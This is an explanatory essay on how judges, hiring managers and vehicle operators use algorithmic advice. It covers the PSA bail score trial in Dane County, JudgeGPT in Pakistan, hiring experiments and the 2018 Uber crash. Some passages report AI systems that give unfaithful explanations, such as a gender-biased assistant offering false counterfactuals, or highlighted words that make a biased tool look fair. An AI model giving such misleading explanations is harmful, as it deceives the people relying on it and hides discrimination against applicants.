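The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a US charity, paid researchers to build the PSA from 1.5 million past cases in about 300 jurisdictions. It published the factors and weights in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The nine factors are the person's age; whether the current charge is for a violent offence; whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest; earlier convictions for misdemeanors (lesser crimes), for felonies (serious crimes) and for violence; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed court dates; and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The PSA does not use race or gender. It combines the factors into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest.

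Take the invented man of 22 who has two prior offences and faces a charge of shoplifting. Suppose that both offences were misdemeanors, that neither led to jail, that he missed one court date last year, and that he already had another charge pending. The points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives him this total for the risk of a new arrest:

| Factor | His answer | Points | Maximum |
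|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | No | 0 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | None | 0 | 2 |
| Missed court dates, past two years | One | 1 | 2 |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | No | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 7 | 13 |

Seven or eight points convert to a score of 5. If the pending charge turns out to belong to someone else, his total drops to 4 points and his score to 3. If police had arrested him after his 23rd birthday, he would have 5 points and a score of 4. If he had been charged with a violent offense instead of shoplifting, this score would still be 5, but the charge would add two points to a separate total and trigger the violence flag.

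A lawyer can also use the table to object to the weights themselves, for example because an unproven charge adds three points while a felony conviction adds only one.

Anyone can do the arithmetic, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires court staff to use software to avoid human error. Every report must also show the defendant's results on all nine factors so that the defendant can check them.

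Each county writes its own framework for turning the scores into recommendations on bail and supervision, and that framework reflects local policy as well as risk.

### Even and odd case numbers

Dane County holds a short hearing for each person in custody, usually within about two days of arrest. The official in charge can release the person on a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return, or demand cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the official a printout with the PSA scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and the recommendation. In every case the official had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer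 sometimes also described the person's job, family and years in the county, none of which the PSA counts.

A single court commissioner, Jason Hanson, conducted the "overwhelming majority" of the hearings, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The trial is therefore close to a study of one man, and it gives little idea of how much other judges would differ from him. The main analysis of his accuracy, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. That paper is less specific about who conducted the hearings, referring in some places to "judges" and in others to "a human judge".

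Staff also calculated the recommendation in the odd-numbered cases but did not show it to him. The counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore show how often he would have agreed with it without seeing it.

| Commissioner agreed with the recommendation | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| When it was a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
| When it was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
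| All cases | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

He agreed with the recommendation in three cases out of four when he saw it (the right-hand column) and in seven out of ten when he did not, so the first figure alone would overstate the printout's influence. On balance, the printout changed about one decision in eighteen. Even when he saw the recommendations, he rejected almost half of those for cash bail.

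### What nobody can observe

Agreement does not show whether his decisions got better. To find out, the researchers had to count two kinds of error. The first is giving a signature bond to someone whom police then arrest again, which appears in court records. The second is requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. No record can show this second error, because the person never got a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective-label problem. The decision under study determines which outcomes can be observed, so a commissioner who demanded cash from everybody would have no visible errors.

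Random assignment can avoid the problem. The counts below are from Imai and colleagues, who used a slightly older version of the data.

| Decision and outcome | Without printout (943 cases) | With printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Chance decided which cases came with a printout, so both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is 70%. Without the printout, 52.4% of cases were such people who got a signature bond, so the other 17.6% must have got cash bail they did not need. With the printout, 53.1% were such people who got a signature bond, which leaves 16.9%. If the share is 65%, the figures are 12.6% and 11.9%. Nobody knows how often the judge demanded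 cash unnecessarily, but the rate is 0.7 percentage points lower with the printout whatever the true share is.

Visible errors also fell, by about 1.1 points. The two drops add up to slightly under two fewer errors per hundred cases, but a simple comparison of these counts has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for each person's record and other details and found that the printout did not change the overall error rate. They also found no significant difference in either kind of error for men, women, white people or non-white people. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found the same for missed court dates and violent arrests.

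The method assumes that the printout could affect a person's later behaviour only through the commissioner's choice of bail. The trial probably didn't quite meet this assumption. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud when announcing a decision. Also, when he referred someone for supervision without setting its level, staff followed the PSA framework in even-numbered cases and their own judgment in odd-numbered ones. Hearing about a score is unlikely to stop anyone from committing a crime, but closer supervision might.

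### The recommendation on its own

No group in the trial had its bail set by the recommendation alone, so the trial doesn't directly show how the recommendation would have performed without the commissioner. When he agreed with it, his decision and the recommendation had the same result. When he granted a signature bond despite a recommendation of cash bail, the records show what the person did. They don't show what the person would have done in the remaining cases, where he required cash despite a recommendation to release. For those cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the recommendation could have had, which gives a range instead of a single figure.

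Even allowing for that range, the recommendation alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the commissioner did. It was not clearly better at avoiding releases that led to a new arrest. Among non-white people, its total error rate was significantly higher than the commissioner's.

Whether the commissioner or the recommendation is better depends on how bad each error is. The researchers tried counting an unnecessary cash bail as anywhere from a hundredth as bad as a new arrest to a hundred times as bad. The evidence favoured the commissioner when the bail was counted as at least 1.78 times as bad, and was inconclusive below that. For violent arrests, the 2024 version of the paper puts this threshold at 0.35 times.

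This is weaker evidence against the risk scores than it looks. In the cases without a printout, the recommendation was for cash bail 36% of the time, and the commissioner required it 25% of the time. A rule that recommends cash bail that much more often will usually also recommend it unnecessarily more often. The county's own framework set the cutoff for recommending cash, and the county could have chosen a different one without changing any PSA scores. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have far surpassed, and its recommendations were also harsher than the commissioner's decisions.

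### The full trial

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on the whole trial. Its larger sample gives clearer evidence that the printout influenced decisions. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the invented shoplifter, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% when he did not. With the printout, more people got cash bail of $500 or less, which accounted for most of the difference.

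Yet outcomes did not change significantly. Police made a new arrest in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, a difference that chance can explain. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant change.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County. People scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. The other is that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, so even perfect predictions would have prevented little misbehavior.

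The second reason can explain why crime and court attendance stayed the same, but not why the commissioner's accuracy did. This is because Ben-Michael and colleagues judged each decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond, whether or not cash bail would have stopped them. A weak score better explains the unchanged accuracy. It also limits what any explanation can do, because understanding how a score works doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

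### What the trial implies about explanations

The trial varied access to the PSA, but everyone who saw the scores also saw the facts behind them, and the points table was public throughout. No group got a score from a secret formula like the one in Loomis's case, so the trial can't show whether being able to read the model helped the commissioner. Perhaps a secret score would have made his decisions worse, and the openness of this one prevented that. The trial does show that a readable model, printed out with its inputs, was not enough to produce a detectable improvement in his decisions.

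Publishing a formula also doesn't help a judge who hasn't looked it up. Greiner and colleagues interviewed Nicholas McNamara, a judge who consulted the printouts when he reviewed bail later in a case. He paid little attention to the violence flag because he didn't know how it was calculated, although the table takes a minute to read. Most of his colleagues did not consult the printouts.

Hanson engaged with the PSA much more closely. He started with the score for missing court and looked at the missed dates behind it, then checked for a pending charge, which the prosecutor did not always know about. He discounted the violence flag as too coarse. He also doubted the definition of a violent crime, which he understood to cover laws with words like "shove" but not firing a gun into a building. Advocates of interpretable models hope for this kind of scrutiny. But when Ben-Michael and colleagues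 analyzed the cases separately by type of recommendation, they found no sign that having the printout made him better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

The PSA is simple enough that a judge may learn to predict its scores, which would hardly be possible with a model that has thousands of variables. Hanson said that as he got used to the PSA, he could partly guess the scores in cases where he had no printout. If so, the two groups differed less than the design intended, and the trial understates the PSA's effect.

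He was also convinced that it improved his decisions, and called it "the best tool I have". In December 2019 the researchers asked what he would say if it turned out to have had no effect on crime, attendance or jail time. He answered, "I'd be astonished." Nobody measured how sure he was of individual decisions, so the trial can't establish whether the printout made him overconfident. But his belief in the tool was clearly no guide to its effect. The county didn't wait for the results either. Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that the PSA would be available for all criminal defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

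Defendants could make less use of the published formula than the worked example suggests. Hearings typically lasted three to seven minutes, and both lawyers got the printout at the same time, usually only minutes before the session began. Hanson often encouraged them to argue from it, with mixed success. The invented shoplifter could lower his score from 5 to 3 by showing that the pending charge was not his, but his lawyer would have to spot the mistake and prove it within those few minutes.

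### Judges who overrule an algorithm

There was little room for overreliance on the risk score in Dane County, though critics of court algorithms often fear that judges will simply defer to the number, and laboratory experiments do find plenty of overreliance. On balance, seeing the printout led the commissioner to follow only about 8 in every 100 cash bail recommendations that he would otherwise have rejected, so overreliance would be uncommon even if all 8 people would have been safe to release. He was an experienced official with a lawyer on each side and a low opinion of the recommendations, however, and a less confident judge might defer more.

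*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found the opposite problem, underreliance, among bail judges who could override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Angelova and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A readable formula might help judges use that information, because it shows them which facts the score leaves out. It is harder to see how the formula would keep a judge from overreacting to a shocking police report.

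These findings seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the human did better than the recommendation. Several differences could explain this. The algorithms were not the same, the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, and the county's framework was harsh. Hanson may also have belonged to the gifted minority. A trial with one main decision maker cannot distinguish between these explanations.

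Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its quality. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who got recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that this fits with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, a judge may expect less blame for releasing someone if a recommendation supported it. Explaining the score would do little to change that motive, because it doesn't depend on the reasoning behind the advice.

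The recommendations in Albright's study were not assigned at random. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that most other field research on court algorithms, including Stevenson and Doleac's, also lacks random assignment. Such studies cover more judges than the Dane County trial, but they rely more on the assumption that cases with and without the algorithm were otherwise alike.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

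In a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomized 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the country's total, to test JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with the country's judicial academy. A judge can ask JudgeGPT to research a point of law, summarise a file or improve a draft, but it gives no risk score. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, passes the ten most relevant extracts to a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The footnotes let the judge check whether the law supports the answer, but they don't explain how the model arrived at it.

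The researchers assigned 1,197 judges to get JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. Another 180 got JudgeGPT with only a general course on technology and law, and 182 got the general course without JudgeGPT. The JudgeGPT training was six 90-minute evening classes in which judges practised on routine court work and learned to look out for invented citations.

Judges who took the targeted classes used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those who got it with the general course. The training also shifted their use towards improving text and summarising, and away from asking open-ended legal questions and having it write whole texts. A judge can see at once whether a clearer version of her own paragraph still says what she meant, but to check an answer about the law she must read the cited cases and consider whether the search missed others. The shift fits Fok and Weld's argument that help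 is useful to the extent that a person can check it, though here the judges learned to choose checkable tasks instead of getting better explanations.

Pakistan reports closed cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts where more judges had JudgeGPT and the targeted training with districts where fewer did. For a district with the median level of exposure, they estimate 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. The judges did not report spending more time on legal research or administration.

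The researchers also checked whether faster work had made judges more careless. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell slightly. A GPT model compared judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the trial began, and the results slightly favoured the judges with JudgeGPT. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers, who compared judgments without knowing which was which, agreed with the model's choice 70.6% of the time and with each other 73.0% of the time.

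Both measures are indirect. A losing party may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much, and a well-written judgment can misread the law. The trial gives good evidence that trained judges got through more cases without an obvious loss of quality, but neither measure shows how often they accepted a wrong answer from JudgeGPT or rejected a right one.

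## Hiring managers shown explained candidate rankings

Unlike the commissioner in Dane County, a hiring manager who uses AI usually can't look up every factor and weight behind a ranking. She sees a ranked list of applicants, perhaps with a few words of explanation beside each name, and she may have information about the applicants that the software lacks. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help her, mostly using invented applicants.

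### What a recruiting dashboard shows

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, looked at recruiting dashboards that software companies advertise on their websites. Most did not mention that AI had produced the results or explain the numbers shown. One ranked job applicants and gave each a letter grade and a "skill match". The applicant in first place had an A, although applicants further down had a much better skill match. The ranking may have been justified, or the software may have made an error, but nothing on the screen would help a manager find out which.

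A hiring manager, like a judge given a risk score, needs to know which facts a ranking used and how much each one counted before she can sensibly disagree with it. For example, an applicant might have ranked first because he asked for a low salary, when the company would gladly pay more for better skills.

How close the ranking was also matters. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) proposes replacing each applicant's single rank with a "rank set", which lists the ranks the applicant might have and the probability of each. If one applicant has a 40% chance of being the best and another has 35%, a manager who prefers the second after meeting both barely contradicts the software. She would need a stronger reason if the figures were 90% and 5%.

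Even a manager who overrules a ranking can judge candidates only by the information she receives. The 22 recruiting professionals interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) believed they had the final say, but generative AI was shaping the information they used to make decisions.

### Three explanations tested on 410 managers

Kalff and Simbeck rebuilt the ranking dashboard with three invented applicants and showed it to 410 HR managers in Germany. Every manager first judged a plain version with only rank, name and skill match. Each then judged a second version with one extra column, which chance picked from three:

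- "Important features" named the inputs that mattered for each applicant, such as expected salary and work experience for the one in first place.
- "What if?" gave a counterfactual for each applicant. For example, the one in third place would have come first with five more years of experience.
- "Ranking criteria" summarised what the model looked for in general: more than five years' experience, an expected salary below €50,000, and additional qualifications.

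None of these columns gives a manager everything she would need. "Expected salary" is listed for both the first and the last applicant, without indicating whether it helped or hurt them. The criteria are listed without weights, and the counterfactuals cover only one change per applicant.

The managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each version was, and how well they could act on it. All three columns raised the combined rating slightly, from 3.10 to 3.31 for important features, from 2.81 to 3.10 for counterfactuals, and from 2.85 to 3.11 for ranking criteria. Kalff and Simbeck merged the five ratings, so there is no separate figure for trust or usability.

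They also tested what the managers understood. Each manager judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering yes, no, or "you can't tell". Someone guessing would get 1.7 right on average. The table shows the average number of correct answers with the plain dashboard and then with the explanation, for managers with low, medium and high AI literacy. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

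| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactuals | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria made every group's answers worse, and counterfactuals made them worse for managers with low AI literacy. Only the high-literacy managers who saw a list of important features clearly improved, from 1.98 on the plain dashboard to 3.35. Some of that gain may be due to chance. The other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard, and a group that starts unusually low by chance tends to score higher the next time anyway. The list probably did help, though, because 3.35 is the best score in the table.

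Kalff and Simbeck suspect that the longer explanations overloaded people, and that counterfactuals are hard to follow because readers have to reason about something that isn't the case. An extra column may also have led people to think they could answer test questions that the dashboard didn't settle, for which the right answer was "You can't tell". The average scores don't show whether this happened.

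Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, and no group saw it twice, so some of the drop could come from tiredness. But tiredness would not explain why the three explanations had such different effects.

### AI literacy and overconfidence

The managers rated their own AI literacy on fifteen statements, such as whether they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Those with medium or high scores liked the dashboard significantly better with any of the three explanations. Ratings from managers with low scores also rose slightly, but not significantly. Some familiarity with AI therefore seems necessary for people to appreciate an explanation. It helped much less reliably with understanding, since even managers with high scores gained understanding only from the important-features explanation.

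On the plain dashboard, the managers who rated their AI literacy highest gave the fewest correct answers. Kalff and Simbeck take this as a sign of overconfidence. The "high literacy" group may therefore mix people who know a lot about AI with people who only think they do. To find out whether real knowledge helps, researchers would have to test managers' knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it themselves.

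When shown the ranking criteria, managers appear to have felt that they understood more than they did. Those with medium and high literacy rated the dashboard better once it included the criteria, but got fewer answers right. However, the rating covered more than comprehension, and nobody asked the managers how many of their answers they thought were correct, so the experiment can't show how well calibrated their confidence was.

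It also didn't have them choose an applicant. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports five experiments on that step with 1,403 students and HR employees. Participants did a simulated personnel selection task with advice that was sometimes wrong, and some also got heatmaps or charts explaining the advice. They often failed to reject the wrong advice, and the explanations did not reduce this overreliance.

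### A fact that the AI didn't have

Managers often have their own reason to doubt a recommendation because they have met the applicant. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) designed an experiment based on such private knowledge, asking 752 people online to act as hiring managers. About three in five had some hiring experience.

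Each applicant had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and "personality fit", which stood for what a manager learns from meeting someone. A formula hidden from participants determined whether hiring the applicant was correct. It weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality fit at 1.5. Participants had to infer the pattern from ten past hiring decisions.

For the first 20 applicants, participants saw only education and experience, which the AI saw too. For the next 20, they also saw a personality fit rating that the AI did not have, and the researchers told them so. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the fit rating but less accurate than people with it.

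Participants made a decision on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct one. They were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The second also saw one short argument for the recommendation, and the third saw three. The text was generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model at the time, and appeared word by word.

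| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the fit rating (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues measure trust by participants' agreement with the AI. When participants and the AI had the same information, reading the AI's reasoning raised agreement by one or two points, which was mostly beneficial because the AI was the better judge. Once participants had the fit rating, the reasoning raised agreement by about four points, even though they knew they had better information than the AI.

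The title's "crowds out" is a strong phrase for this result. People who saw the extensive reasoning still gained about four-fifths as much accuracy as those who saw none. The gain is measured between two rounds, and the reasoning had slightly improved accuracy in the first, so part of the shortfall may reflect a higher starting point. The agreement rates are more direct evidence that people gave their own knowledge less weight.

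### How an explanation drowns out private knowledge

A sample from the experiment shows how this can happen. An applicant has 1 for education and 3 for experience. The AI-generated argument is that the company once rejected someone with 4 for education and the same experience, so it should not hire this weaker applicant. That argument is reasonable with only two facts to go on.

Now suppose the manager knows that the applicant has a personality fit of 5 and that the rejected person had a fit of 1. Under the formula, the applicant scores 1 + 3.6 + 7.5 = 12.1, and the rejected person scored 4 + 3.6 + 1.5 = 9.1. The applicant now scores higher, so the old rejection is no longer a reason to turn them down. Nothing in the AI's text is false, but the manager has to notice that the argument depends on the missing fact and work out how much that fact changes.

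In the sample of past decisions that Chen and colleagues print, the company hired one applicant and rejected another, though both had 3 for education and 2 for experience. Something else must have made the difference, and a fluent argument based on education and experience draws attention away from it.

The AI's argument also repeats the shared education and experience ratings, which the manager has already used in her first decision. If she treats the argument as new support, she counts those ratings twice, much as the judge in Loomis may have counted a criminal record twice. Personality fit appears on the screen only as a number, with no argument for it.

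People may also treat the presence of reasoning as a sign of competence. This would fit the finding that three arguments raised agreement no more than one did. It would also explain why telling participants about the AI's blind spot didn't solve the problem. They relied on the AI less once they had the extra fact, but those who had read its reasoning still relied on it too much.

The way Chen and colleagues prepared the text limits what their result shows. Gemini's original reasoning was too long to read, so they had a model rewrite it. They asked for three reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version and ruled out conclusions like "difficult to decide" in the brief one. These instructions would have removed most of the doubts in the original. They distinguish a model's reasoning from XAI because a model reasons to get better answers, not to explain them, but a one-sided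 summary shown to a manager works as a post-hoc explanation. A text ending with a question for the manager about personality fit might have had a different effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

Participants also never learned whether their decisions were correct, so they couldn't discover that trusting the fit rating led to better decisions. Real managers are only slightly better placed, since they rarely find out how a rejected applicant would have done.

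### Reports that give recruiters something new

In that experiment, the human had information that the AI lacked. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied the opposite case, in which the AI gathers information that the recruiter lacks. They ran two experiments on micro1, an online recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. The vacancies were real, whereas the other hiring experiments described so far used simulated tasks.

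micro1's AI interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report that rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the interview. Some recruiters saw each applicant's CV and a score for how well its keywords matched the job. Others also saw the AI's report. Chance decided which kind of recruiter an applicant got. The recruiters shortlisted 140 people, and hiring managers who didn't know about the experiment interviewed the 108 who turned up.

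If people who missed this final interview count as failures, 46% of the applicants recruiters chose with the report passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. Because there were so few finalists, the difference of 17.5 points has a margin of error of about 17 points. Each recruiter worked in only one of the two groups, so some of the difference could come from differences between the recruiters.

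The second experiment built the AI interview into the application process for a junior programming job with 34,493 applicants. The pass rates, counted the same way, were 54% with the AI interview and 34% without. Each group had only 35 finalists, so chance could explain the raw difference, but the difference grew and became statistically significant after Aka and colleagues adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. Applicants bore most of the burden, and three-quarters of those invited to the AI interview did not complete it.

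The reports seem to have helped because CVs are unreliable. In the second experiment, 21% of the applicants who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer who reviewed 60 of the interviews agreed with the AI on 96% of such judgments. Recruiters with the report also chose people with weaker keyword scores and stronger demonstrated skills.

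None of this depended on the recruiters understanding how the AI worked, and micro1 keeps its prompts and its method of combining ratings secret. Recruiters could have checked the ratings against the full transcript, but they rarely opened the link to it. The report helped by giving them new and mostly accurate information, which an explanation of a CV ranking cannot do. No group got the same report with an explanation added, so the experiments can't show whether an explanation would have helped further. The experiments also mostly covered junior technical jobs, and candidates who pass an interview may not do the job well.

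The simulated tasks showed everyone the AI's advice. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) instead uses real recruiting data from Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the AI's recommendations, often based on how difficult the job seems.

### Whether explanations expose biased recommendations

People who hire with the help of a biased AI tend to follow its recommendations. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose a race-biased AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose from each racial group equally often. According to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, 528 people took part, and each screen showed a job description and five CVs, with a recommendation beside each CV. One might expect an explanation to make such a bias visible.

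In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 people chose between pairs of invented applicants. They judged 20 pairs alone, 20 with an AI assistant, and another 20 alone. When a pair consisted of a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the woman to half of the participants and the man to the other half. Some participants also got a counterfactual explanation, for example that the assistant would have recommended the other applicant if her education had been better.

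Only 8 of the 294 mentioned any systematic bias afterwards. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the assistant or how much they trusted it. They couldn't have done much to reveal the bias, because they were false. The assistant chose by gender in those pairs, and better education would not have changed its recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about explanations like these, which are plausible but unfaithful.

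The explanations did have an odd effect later, when participants went back to judging alone. Those who had seen no explanations leaned further towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen them leaned the other way. Kuhl and Bush suggest that people may have reacted against being steered. A new bias in the opposite direction is not an improvement in judgment, and the result rests on only 130 of the participants.

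*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook that uses a recruitment tool as its example, suggests showing whether someone with similar characteristics but a different gender or ethnicity would get the same decision. A true counterfactual of this kind would have revealed this assistant's bias, because the decision would have changed in every mixed pair.

The most informative test of the question used faithful explanations. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) had 600 lay people read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search for candidates online face a similar task. The AI's six errors all matched gender stereotypes. It labeled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

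Schoeffer and colleagues built two simple models that gave identical recommendations for these biographies. One relied on words about the work, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" or "dance". A third of the participants saw the first model's words highlighted, a third saw the second model's, and a third saw no highlighting.

| | No explanation | Work words | Gendered words |
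|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Gap between women and men professors taken for teachers | 19.3 points | wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were no larger than chance could explain, and someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57%. Neither explanation made people better at telling the AI's mistakes from its correct answers. But showing people gendered words halved the gap between errors about men and errors about women. People who saw these words became suspicious and overruled the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. They labeled more women as professors, including some who were teachers, and more men as teachers, including some who were professors. The total number of errors stayed about the same.

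Highlighting words about work had the opposite effect. Participants rated the model that highlighted these words as fairer, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 2.5 for the other, although both made the same recommendations. They then overruled fewer of its mistakes about men, and the gender gap grew. A company could therefore make a biased tool look fair by choosing which words to highlight.

Bias is also harder to spot when it works through a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact correlated with gender or race. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), which did not concern hiring, explanations helped people recognise unfairness when the model used gender directly but not when it used a proxy. Yet overall, people who saw explanations made decisions that were less balanced between men and women than people who saw none did.

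A more promising approach is to report the bias itself. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people making parole decisions received explanations designed to highlight racial bias in the AI's recommendations, and their decisions became less biased. Such explanations draw on a pattern across many cases, which a manager cannot see from one ranking. However, the explanations did not significantly reduce people's general tendency to defer to the AI, and the experiment did not test hiring decisions.

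A manager who sees the bias must also want to correct it. In a simulated hiring and lending experiment for the European Commission, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that participants ignored much of the advice in line with their own prejudices, for instance about which nationalities were reliable. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

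## Drivers who supervise automated vehicles

Someone supervising an automated car may have only a second or two to overrule it, whereas a judge can take time to think about a risk score. The car's driving also affects pedestrians, who see no display and get no explanation.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

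### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. It was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road, with an Uber employee at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
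|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
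| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The changes in classification mattered because the system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was walking across the road, but after each change the system treated her as a new object. It then assumed that she was stationary or that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

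At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and a one-second delay before braking began. Uber had programmed this delay for emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but she got no alert when it started. When it ended, the hardest braking the system allowed could not have prevented the collision, so the system was designed only to slow the car gradually and sound an alarm. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg.

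From six seconds until about one second before impact, a camera inside the car recorded the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone was streaming a television show. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that served as the system's display, but the tablet recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

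The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed recordings of their behavior.

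Investigators could later explain why the car had not braked, but nobody in the car had that explanation in time to use it. Even so, a better display probably would not have saved Herzberg. A faithful explanation 2.5 seconds before impact would have read something like "bicycle in the next lane, not in our path". An operator watching her phone would have missed it, while one watching the road would have seen a woman walking towards the car's lane and known to brake without it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

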